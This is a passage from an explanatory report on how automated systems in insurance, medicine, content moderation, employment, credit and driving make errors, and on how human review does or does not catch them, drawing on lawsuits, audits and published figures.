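The harm in the Dutch affair seems to have come more from the rule than from the automation. Officials reviewed the flagged applications and judges heard the parents' appeals, yet for years both applied the all-or-nothing reading of the law. Showing officials why the model had flagged a family would have spared some innocent parents an investigation, but a parent who really had paid €100 too little would still have lost the whole allowance.

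Robodebt came close to a direct test of whether human involvement prevents harm. In its first phase, before the department moved the process online, compliance officers worked on the cases and still used income averaging to raise debts. Automation then allowed the department to pursue far more people with the same unlawful method. Tribunal members rejected the same calculations because they could ask whether an average proved anything, while the department's officers had instructions to use averaging.

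## What happens when algorithms decide on treatment and insurance cover?

In many American states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds, so the best-known disputes about automated denials are about what the doctor did before signing the denial. Regulators have let a few clinical systems act without a doctor checking each result, such as software that screens people with diabetes for eye disease.

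### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is a fixed rule used by Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments, and the diagnoses for which it will pay for each one. When a bill arrives, software compares the diagnosis code with the list. If they match, Cigna can pay automatically. If they don't, the software sends the claim to a Cigna doctor, who signs the denial.

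Internal records reported by ProPublica in 2023 show that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A later ProPublica story, reposted by the doctors' group PNHP, said Cigna's dashboards allowed four minutes for a prior authorization, a decision made before treatment on whether to cover it. At four minutes each, the same claims would have taken 20,000 hours. One former Cigna doctor described signing 50 denials in ten seconds.

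Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these denials for a $350 vitamin D test that had found a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favor seven months after the test.

Cigna replies that PxDx speeds up payment and never stops anyone from getting care, since the patient has already had the treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another figure. It said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

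A fast denial can still be correct. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PxDx, argues that the system only found claims Cigna was entitled to refuse. If a plan doesn't cover a test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who spent ten minutes on the claim would also have to refuse it. But a doctor who never opens the file can't notice that a clinic entered the wrong code, or that the patient has a second condition that justifies the test.

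Errors are also unlikely to surface because the sums involved are small. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nerves, and considered adding the test to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Few people will fight an insurer for months over $135, and Cigna estimated that only 5% would appeal a PxDx denial.

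### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

nH Predict estimates how long someone will need post-acute care, meaning care after a hospital stay, often in a nursing facility. It belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest provider of the private Medicare plans known as Medicare Advantage. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, explains that the software compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and produces a number of days.

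A prediction of this kind can be accurate on average and still be a bad reason to end a particular patient's care. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family alleges that the insurer stopped paying because of the algorithm, and they paid for nearly a year of further care until he died.

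Optum, the UnitedHealth division that owns naviHealth, says that nH Predict only helps plan care and that doctors decide what is medically necessary. Even if this is formally true, the doctors may have little freedom. Potter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If managers applied the target to each patient, someone with a predicted stay of 20 days would have had a margin of less than five hours. The target is good evidence of pressure on staff, but not of why UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for a particular patient.

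### Did automation raise the denial rate?

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, has the best figures from before and after automation. The staff obtained more than 280,000 pages from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers.

| UnitedHealthcare | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-acute requests denied | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |
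| All requests denied | 7.3% | – | – | 7.6% |

The denial rate for nursing facilities rose ninefold, but the overall rate barely moved, so anyone relying on the published figures would have missed the change. The investigators found no sign that patients needed less post-acute care than before. Some insurers relaxed their rules during the pandemic, which may have temporarily held denials down, but the 2022 rate was also far above the 2019 rate.

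In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model for automating its reviews, which approved some requests by itself and set others aside for staff. According to the minutes of a committee meeting, requests were handled faster and more were denied. The committee was told that the denials rose because the new process found "contraindicated evidence missed in the original review". If that explanation is right, some of the extra denials corrected earlier mistakes. The committee tentatively approved the model a month later. In December 2022 a working group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed.

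This evidence doesn't prove that software caused the increase, because UnitedHealthcare also handed more of this work to naviHealth, whose staff, targets and instructions could have raised denials without an algorithm. At Humana, another of the three insurers, denials for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed the cost of these hospitals. The investigators could not tell how much Humana used predictive software for denials. At CVS, the third insurer, the post-acute denial rate stayed fairly stable, but the number of post-acute requests it reviewed grew by 57.5%, while its membership grew by about 40%.

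CVS's records also show that it tested a model built to maximise approvals and found that the model approved too many requests that the company thought should be denied. CVS called these "mistake" approvals, but a patient's doctor might have called some of them correct. An insurer's accuracy figures therefore depend on whose decisions it treats as correct.

### What a 95% reversal rate means

The figure most often quoted about nH Predict, a "90% error rate", is a reversal rate for appealed denials rather than an error rate. It comes from the Lokken lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

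In June 2026 the US health department's Office of Inspector General published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, which covers requests for nursing facility admission that 19 insurers handled in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those they reviewed on appeal. Out of every 1,000 denials, about 171 were reversed on appeal, 9 were upheld on appeal, and 820 were never appealed.

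naviHealth handled half of all the requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. On appeal, insurers overturned 97% of its denials. The watchdog's summary doesn't mention nH Predict, and naviHealth may have handled different kinds of patients, so the gap cannot be put down to the software.

Insurers have reasons to reverse a denial even when they think it was right. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) explains that if an insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's quality rating. AHIP, the insurers' association, told Becker's Payer Issues that the watchdog had ignored the context of the denials, such as missing documents. An appeal that supplies a missing document can succeed even if the insurer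 judged the original request correctly.

Reversal rates also vary between insurers, and ranged from 14% to 86% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its nursing-facility denials that were appealed, Becker's Payer Issues reports. Either nearly all of these denials were wrong, or the company reverses nearly any denial that is appealed. In the second case, whether a frail patient gets a nursing bed depends largely on whether someone appeals.

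A successful appeal doesn't undo all the harm. KFF reports that an initial denial delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average, and many patients pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital.

### The lawsuits in late 2026

Several of the central claims remain unproven:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Cigna's doctors averaged 1.2 seconds per PxDx denial | Internal records support it; Cigna disputes it |
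| Cigna's doctors gave these claims no meaningful review | Alleged; Cigna denies it |
| UnitedHealthcare's post-acute denial rate rose from 8.7% to 22.7% | Established from company data |
| nH Predict replaced doctors' judgement | Alleged; Optum denies it |
| nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time | Alleged; inferred from appeals |

The suit against UnitedHealth began in November 2023. The court dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the plaintiffs argue that the company broke its contracts by not having clinical staff and physicians make the decisions, as the contracts promised. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealthcare to hand over documents from as far back as 2017, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The company must also identify the medical directors and care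 coordinators involved in denying coverage to 300 potential class members. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

Cigna's case is at a similar stage. In March 2025 the judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. According to Cigna, the judge found that the plaintiffs could point to nothing in their plans that required coverage or prohibited a system like PxDx. The plaintiffs can still pursue their claims that Cigna breached its duty to members and competed unfairly. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, and the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs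 seek class status on 29 October. The court had earlier set a trial for 30 November 2027. A second PxDx suit is under way in Connecticut, and Humana faces a class action over its use of nH Predict.

Even if the patients win, the case might not show how many denials were wrong. The contract claim against UnitedHealth depends on who made the decisions, not on whether they were medically right. The plaintiffs also want damages for overpaid premiums. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) argues that a plan with algorithmic denials was worth less than they paid for it. A jury could award those damages without looking at anyone's medical file.

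### Laws that require a clinician, and Medicare's WISeR

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying cover on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another qualified professional may do so. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent judgement.

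The wording of the Arizona law matters more than the doctor's signature, because doctors also signed Cigna's PxDx denials. A law requiring only a signature would not have prevented those denials. The plaintiffs in the California case argue that the denials already broke an older state law requiring licensed physicians to decide what is medically necessary.

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026 it began testing it in six states under a programme called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Private companies use AI to check requests for a short list of services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some nerve stimulators. Software may help approve a request, but a licensed clinician must make any denial.

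The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to deny too much. A fall in spending can't show that WISeR is working, because wrongful denials also save money. Medicare could check whether the denials were correct by reviewing a random sample of them, as the watchdog did for private insurers in its 2022 report.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first system allowed to give a screening result for this disease without a specialist reading the images. A clinic worker photographs both eyes. The software then refers the patient to an eye specialist, advises another screening in 12 months, or rejects the pictures as too poor to use.

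*Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the software on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. Specialists at a separate reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and the researchers used those grades as the reference standard, the best available answer to compare the software against. The software caught 87.2% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). It could give a result for 96.1% of patients.

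If 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, at these rates the software refers 174 of them to a specialist and misses 26. It also refers 74 people without the disease. Of the 752 people it clears, about one in 29 has the disease. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on the alternative, which for many people with diabetes is no eye exam that year.

The FDA restricted the system to adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the eye disease. People with symptoms such as blurred vision should go straight to a specialist. The software doesn't test for glaucoma or other conditions, so a patient with a clear result may still have one of them.

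### Reporting normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European approval in 2022 to report chest X-rays without a radiologist, but only those it classifies as normal with high confidence. A person reports all the others.

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested such software on past X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. Expert chest radiologists had judged 1,100 abnormal and 429 normal. The software recognised 1,090 of the abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and missed one of the 617 with critical findings. The hospitals had identified only about 72% of the abnormal X-rays in their original reports, although busy radiologists may leave out harmless findings that an expert in a study would record.

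Because of this caution, the software cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 7.8% of the whole workload. It also cleared the 10 abnormal X-rays it had missed, so one in 13 of those it would have reported as normal was abnormal. That share would be lower at a clinic where most patients are healthy.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions and excludes controlled drugs such as opioid painkillers. The system asks the patient questions and passes doubtful cases to a doctor. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software handles that class alone.

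The evidence behind the pilot is weaker than the evidence for the eye test. Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, or all but four. But urgent care is a different task from renewing a blood pressure drug, and agreement with a doctor doesn't show that the patient did well. The first 250 renewals are a better test, but a dangerous mistake that happens once in 1,000 renewals would probably not appear among them.

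### Why the clinical error rates are better known

Researchers could test the eye and X-ray systems because each has one narrow task and experts can judge the same image independently. They tested them before the software dealt with patients alone. Insurance tools are harder to test because no image shows how many days of nursing care a 91-year-old needs, and reasonable doctors will disagree. Insurers could still have asked independent doctors to decide a few hundred cases without seeing the prediction, then compared their answers with the tool's. Instead, most of what outsiders know about the tools' errors comes from the minority of patients who appealed.

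The systems also handle doubtful cases differently. ChestLink acts alone only when its confidence is high, and the other X-rays go to a radiologist, who can see the whole image. PxDx also sent its unfavourable cases to a doctor, but the former employees said that doctor saw no patient records.

Little seems to have been published on patients harmed by clinical AI that acted without a clinician checking it. This is weak reassurance, because the trials measured accuracy and did not follow the people whom the software had wrongly cleared. A patient whose eye disease was missed is told that the screening found nothing, and may later blame their diabetes, rather than the missed diagnosis, when their sight begins to fail.

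## How often do automated systems wrongly reject applicants, dismiss workers or ban users?

EU law requires large social media companies to publish how many posts they restrict and how often their software makes mistakes. The companies report that between one in 500 and one in seven of these automated decisions is wrong, depending on the platform. Employers and lenders publish nothing similar, so the evidence on wrongful dismissals and rejections comes mainly from lawsuits and experiments.

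### What platforms have to publish

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a platform that restricts someone's post to send them a statement of its reasons and file a copy in a public database. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed about 3.8 billion of these statements from 367 platforms over 180 days. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

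These totals are a poor guide to social media because Google Shopping files most of the statements, almost all of them about product listings that the service doesn't accept (Maynard, *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*). The eight largest social media platforms filed 630 million statements in the second half of 2025 (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*).

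The 43% is doubtful too. X labelled nearly all its decisions as made without automation, which the researchers consider implausible because it made practically all of them on the day the content appeared. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their own reports but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated, while TikTok marked 91%. So the true share on social media is probably higher than the database shows.

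Platforms must also publish reports every six months, which now include measures of how well their software works. The table covers actions platforms took on their own initiative against content that broke their rules.

| Platform | Actions in its own report | Same actions in the EU database | Stated accuracy | Stated precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million | 91.8% | 97.6% |
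| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million | 100% | 96% |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 53.1 million | 100% | 97% |
| YouTube, without ads | 30 million | 0.2 million | 98.9% | 86.4% |
| X | 20.9 million | None | 98.8% | 99.8% |

Precision is the share of the software's actions that were correct, so 100% minus the precision gives the share that were wrong. Accuracy also counts the harmless posts the software rightly left alone, and there are so many of these that accuracy can be high even when the software misses most bad posts and many of its removals are wrong. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million break the rules, and the software removes 100 posts, 14 of them by mistake. One in seven of its removals is wrong and it has missed 914 bad posts, yet its accuracy is 99.9%. YouTube's figures look similar, with a stated recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the software catches) of only 0.15%.

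The first two columns describe the same activity and should match, but for YouTube they differ by a factor of more than 150. The companies produce all these numbers themselves, and Maynard points out that nobody audits them.

### How many of TikTok's removals were wrong?

TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU between July and December 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Social Media Today reports that software handled 93.8% of the violating content without human review, and that TikTok confirmed 97.6% of the automated decisions as correct.

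That makes about 105 million automated removals. If 2.4% were wrong, TikTok's software wrongly removed about 2.5 million videos, comments and other posts in six months, or nearly 14,000 a day. The result depends heavily on which of TikTok's totals one starts from:

| Starting figure | Share automated | Wrong decisions at 2.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 112 million removals | 93.8% | 2.5 million |
| 169.2 million actions in the EU database | 91% | 3.7 million |
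| 258.7 million actions in TikTok's report | 91% | 5.6 million |

The two larger totals probably include milder measures, such as showing a video to fewer people. The estimate of 2.5 million also rests on several assumptions:

- TikTok checked a typical sample of removals. If it checked mostly removals that users had complained about, 2.5 million is too high. If it counted every removal nobody complained about as correct, 2.5 million is too low.
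- The people checking were right. If they tended to go along with the software, they missed some of its errors.
- The software is as precise with comments as with videos, although a short sarcastic comment may be harder to judge.
- TikTok's rules are themselves reasonable. A "correct" removal is one that follows the rules, even if the post did no harm.

At this scale, raising precision from 95% to 99.2% would cut wrongful removals from about 5.3 million to about 840,000.

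In its previous report, TikTok (2025) gave 27.8 million removals and an accuracy of 99.2%, which would imply about 222,000 mistakes. The apparent elevenfold rise in mistakes is mostly an artefact. Global Dating Insights notes that the later total includes comments, and TikTok's new headline figure is precision, not accuracy. Comparing the two reports directly would therefore suggest a sharp fall in quality that may not have happened.

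Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024. If those moderators had only checked automated removals, each would have had about 210 to check a day, with two minutes for each. They could conceivably have checked every removal, but nobody would have been left to look at the harmful posts the software had missed.

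### What happens when users appeal

By February 2026, users had appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms had reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Some of these decisions were made by people, so the reversal rate doesn't measure software errors alone. TikTok's stated error rate of 2.4% is consistent with this higher figure because users with a good case are more likely to appeal.

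Users who lose an internal appeal can take the dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, takes disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, including account suspensions from the previous six months (*Transparency Report*, 2026). In the first half of 2025, independent bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People who take a dispute this far presumably have unusually strong cases or are unusually persistent, but the result still suggests that the platforms' internal appeals miss some errors.

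### Discord's ban on chessboards

In 2026, Discord banned thousands of users who had done nothing wrong. A ban can do much more harm than the removal of a comment, because the user may lose their friends' contact details, years of messages and any community they run.

Discord compares uploaded images with known harmful material. It looks for similar images as well as identical ones, since otherwise anyone could evade the check by cropping a picture slightly. This means innocent images sometimes match. When the software flagged an image, it was therefore supposed to pause the user's uploads until a staff member had looked at it.

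Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* reports that a bug made Discord's software ban users' accounts. It also stopped the bans from ending automatically. Discord maintained that a member of its safety team always reviews flagged content before it takes action, but these users lost their accounts anyway. A user could stay banned even after a reviewer cleared the flagged image, such as a picture of a chessboard.

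Discord began mistakenly banning users in May 2026, and had banned about 8,200 accounts before it banned another 200 or so one weekend in July. That last group made the problem public. Its members had posted images containing grids, such as chessboards, spreadsheets and Minecraft inventories, and they compared notes online. The Verge's *Discord accidentally banned over 8,000 people for posting grids* reports that the company's technology chief, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, then disclosed the roughly 8,000 other cases. Those users had posted other kinds of images, so they had no obvious pattern to notice. It seems that they were locked out for up to two months and that each complaint looked like an isolated case.

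Discord acknowledged the error on 7 July, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026). The company said it had restored every account and should have caught the problem sooner, but X users attached a note to its post disputing that every account was back.

Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, so the bug affected about one in 24,000 of them. A quality check on a random sample of accounts would almost certainly have missed it. Counting the banned users whom staff had already cleared would have caught it in days, because there should have been none.

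### Drivers dismissed by software

Uber's fraud software applies dozens of rules to drivers' trips. Four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud argued in the Dutch courts that the software had in effect dismissed them. Uber replied that a specialised team investigated every alert and that two employees had to agree to close an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as meaningful human involvement, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

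The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023 about three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber had not shown how its employees influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers. Fountain Court Chambers quotes the court's conclusion that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing his account, and the court accepted that a person had really taken part in that decision. An interview is a sensible thing to look for because it lets the driver supply a fact the software lacks, such as a closed road that explains a detour.

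In another Dutch case, a court ordered Uber in April 2021 to reinstate drivers "dismissed by algorithm", according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). International Employment Lawyer's *Uber contest Dutch judgment reinstating drivers* reports that the order was a default judgment covering six drivers. Courts give default judgments when the defendant does not turn up to argue, so the order is poor evidence that the software was wrong about those six.

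In August 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber nearly €825 million over automated driver deactivations from 2018 to 2022, following a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the regulator found that no human was involved when Uber temporarily suspended drivers its software flagged for suspected fraud, or when it suspended or permanently removed drivers for low customer ratings. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent removals. It told Reuters that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, reports Sterling in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

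The figure of 126 leaves out temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. Uber calls these brief, but even a brief suspension stops a driver's income from Uber. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* notes that the regulator has published no count of its own. The fine also doesn't depend on how many of the drivers had really cheated, so Uber could have broken the law even if it was right about most of them.

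Amazon Flex, which pays people to deliver parcels in their own cars, has a similar reputation, and there is even less data about it. The AI Incident Database's *Algorithmic management systems* summarises reports that Amazon dismissed Flex drivers on the basis of automated ratings, with minimal human involvement and no chance to defend themselves. Things outside the drivers' control affected the ratings. Soper's *Fired by Bot at Amazon* (2021), the best-known investigation, written for Bloomberg, drew on interviews with 15 drivers, four of whom said Amazon had wrongly dismissed them. Former managers told Soper that Amazon knew the software would make mistakes but found it cheaper to accept them than to pay people to investigate, as long as drivers were easy to replace. Amazon called the drivers' accounts anecdotal. An error rate can't be calculated from 15 drivers whom a journalist chose to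 interview, and if the managers are right, Amazon may not have wanted to calculate one itself.

Some other cases in the database concern identity checks that repeatedly fail the same people. Uber reportedly locked out transgender drivers whose appearance had changed, and a Black Uber Eats courier, Pa Edrissa Manjang, said he lost his job after facial recognition failures. In Italy, the delivery company Glovo sent an automated dismissal email to Sebastian Galassi, a courier who had died in an accident while working.

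### Why rejected applicants seldom find out

A rejected job applicant usually can't tell whether the software made a mistake, whereas a dismissed driver knows what happened on the trips in question and can tell whether the accusation is false. If 200 people apply for one job, even a perfect system rejects 199 of them, and a strong candidate rejected by mistake gets the same email as the weakest. The employer doesn't find out either, because it only sees how well the people it hired perform.

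Many applicants do not know that they can ask for a human to intervene. PPC Land cites a survey by the Dutch regulator in which nearly two in five residents were unaware that they have this right when an automated system makes a decision about them. The ICO's findings on British recruitment suggest that employers may not admit to automated decisions either, but the findings do not show how many of the rejections were wrong.

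Two American lawsuits may force the release of more information. In one, Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to process applications. He had been rejected more than 100 times, once at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after applying. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed him to sue Workday as an agent of the employers, and in May 2025 it let other applicants aged 40 and over join his age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Workday said in a filing that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. That total includes decisions by people who used the software only to send the rejection email, and it doesn't show how many rejections were wrongful. Workday says that its customers, not its tools, make the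 hiring decisions.

Atherton lists a January 2026 complaint alleging that another supplier, Eightfold AI, secretly scored applicants for employers. The plaintiffs rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets Americans see and dispute the reports that companies sell about them. If a court decides that a hiring score is one of these reports, applicants could see their scores and correct them. That might reveal more errors than a finding of discrimination would.

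### One tool, many employers

Suppose a well-qualified person applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly screens out 20% of good applicants. If the employers make their mistakes independently, she gets past the screening at eight of them on average.

Now suppose six of the ten buy the same tool. It still wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants, but always the same ones.

| | Average number of employers that let her through |
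|---|---|
| Ten independent employers | 8 |
| Shared tool accepts her | 9.2 |
| Shared tool rejects her | 3.2 |

Four in five good applicants are better off than before, but one in five loses more than half their chances. Good applicants still have eight chances on average, and each employer still wrongly rejects 20% of them, so none of the ten employers could detect the problem from its own records. Detecting it requires data from several employers, which in practice only the supplier has.

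Employers can set up the same product with different requirements, which would weaken this effect, but buying from different suppliers may not remove it. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups and colleagues (2023) compared competing commercial systems for classifying images, speech and text, and found some people whose data every system misclassified. The study did not cover hiring tools, but those from rival suppliers may well be trained on similar data.

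### Testing the screening models

Researchers can't easily tell who deserved a job, so most audits change the name on a CV and see whether the result changes. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, used more than 500 real CVs and more than 500 job descriptions across nine occupations. They put names associated with Black or white men or women on the CVs, then had three language models rank the CVs by how well they matched each job. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests and female-associated names in 11%.

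The 85% figure is the share of tests in which the researchers found a statistically significant preference for white-associated names. It doesn't measure the size of the disadvantage, because a tiny but consistent preference could produce the same figure. The researchers tested open models that they could run themselves, and an employer's product might add other steps.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), a later audit, found bias in the opposite direction. The researchers asked several leading chatbot models whether to interview candidates. With simple prompts, instructions to avoid discrimination seemed to work. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and an instruction to be very selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. Companies have since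 replaced the models tested in both audits. Results for one model, or even one prompt, are weak evidence about another, which is a good reason to test each system in the setting where an employer uses it.

### Recruiters and moderators make mistakes too

People treated applicants unfairly before employers bought hiring software. In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, and people almost certainly read most of them. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) reports that 9.7% of CVs with white-sounding names got a callback, compared with 6.5% of those with Black-sounding names.

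In a much larger experiment, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The smaller gap doesn't show that software helped, because the two studies covered different employers and jobs, and some of the large companies may have used screening software while others did not.

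There is also direct evidence that software can do part of a recruiter's job better. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a person or with an AI. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer and 17% more likely to be in the job a month later. Human recruiters made the final decision in both groups, so the result supports automated interviews but not automated rejections. Keeping a recruiter doesn't guarantee fairness either, since people who review discriminatory recommendations often follow them.

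The most quoted error rate for human moderators comes from Mark Zuckerberg's *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* (2018), which said that Facebook's reviewers decided wrongly in more than one in ten cases. That is over four times the 2.4% TikTok reports for its software. The comparison is unfair to the reviewers, who tend to get the difficult posts while software deals with obvious spam. But if people with that error rate had reviewed all 105 million of TikTok's automated removals, there would probably have been no fewer wrongful removals.

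### Credit refusals

Lenders can refuse an application in seconds without anyone reading it, and since the SCHUFA ruling a credit score itself may count as an automated decision. PPC Land lists several later European decisions. Austria's data protection authority ruled certain automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025, and two months later a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes. These cases concern what companies must disclose or stop doing, and don't give an error rate.

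An error rate for refusals is hard to define. Suppose a bank's software refuses 1,000 people who each want to borrow €1,000, and 850 of them would have repaid with €80 in interest. Lending to all 1,000 would earn €68,000 in interest but lose €150,000 if the other 150 repaid nothing. The bank was right to refuse the group, even though 85% of them would have repaid. Whether it wronged those 850 people depends on whether it could have identified them at a reasonable cost.

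Refusals based on false information are less debatable. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012) covers 1,001 people who checked their credit reports with expert help. About 26% found at least one potentially important mistake, and 5% moved to a better risk category after the credit agencies corrected their reports. This evidence is old and comes from one country, and a better category doesn't always turn a refusal into a loan. Even software that applied its rules perfectly would have misjudged those people based on the uncorrected reports, as would a loan officer.

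Lenders know far more about which borrowers they should have refused than about which refused applicants would have repaid, because only people who get a loan can default on it. A bank could estimate how often its software wrongly refuses people by approving a few hundred applicants, chosen at random from those the software would refuse, and seeing how many repay. If the 1,000 refusals above are typical, a trial with 300 applicants would cost about €25,000.

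## Are driverless cars safer or more dangerous than supervised ones?

Nobody knows whether driverless cars in general are safer than cars that drive themselves while a person watches, because Waymo is the only operator that regularly publishes its driverless mileage. Waymo's driverless taxis crash much less often than human drivers in the same cities. Its record is also the best example in any sector of a harm rate based on properly measured exposure, in this case miles driven.

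### Who has to watch the road

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses an industry scale that runs from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (able to drive itself anywhere). In a Level 2 car, the software can steer and control the speed, but the driver must stay fully engaged. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are Level 2 systems. A Level 4 car, such as a Waymo taxi, does all the driving within certain limits, such as one city, and nobody on board has to be ready to take over. Level 3 cars, which let drivers look away until the software alerts them to take over, are very rare, and Level 5 cars don't exist yet.

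A Level 2 driver is a human on the loop, while a Level 4 car carrying only passengers has nobody in that role. Companies often put a safety driver in a Level 4 car during testing, and that person has much the same job as someone supervising Autopilot.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out which crashes companies must report. It has applied since June 2025.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5, with or without a safety driver |
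|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a struck pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | No report | Report the following month |

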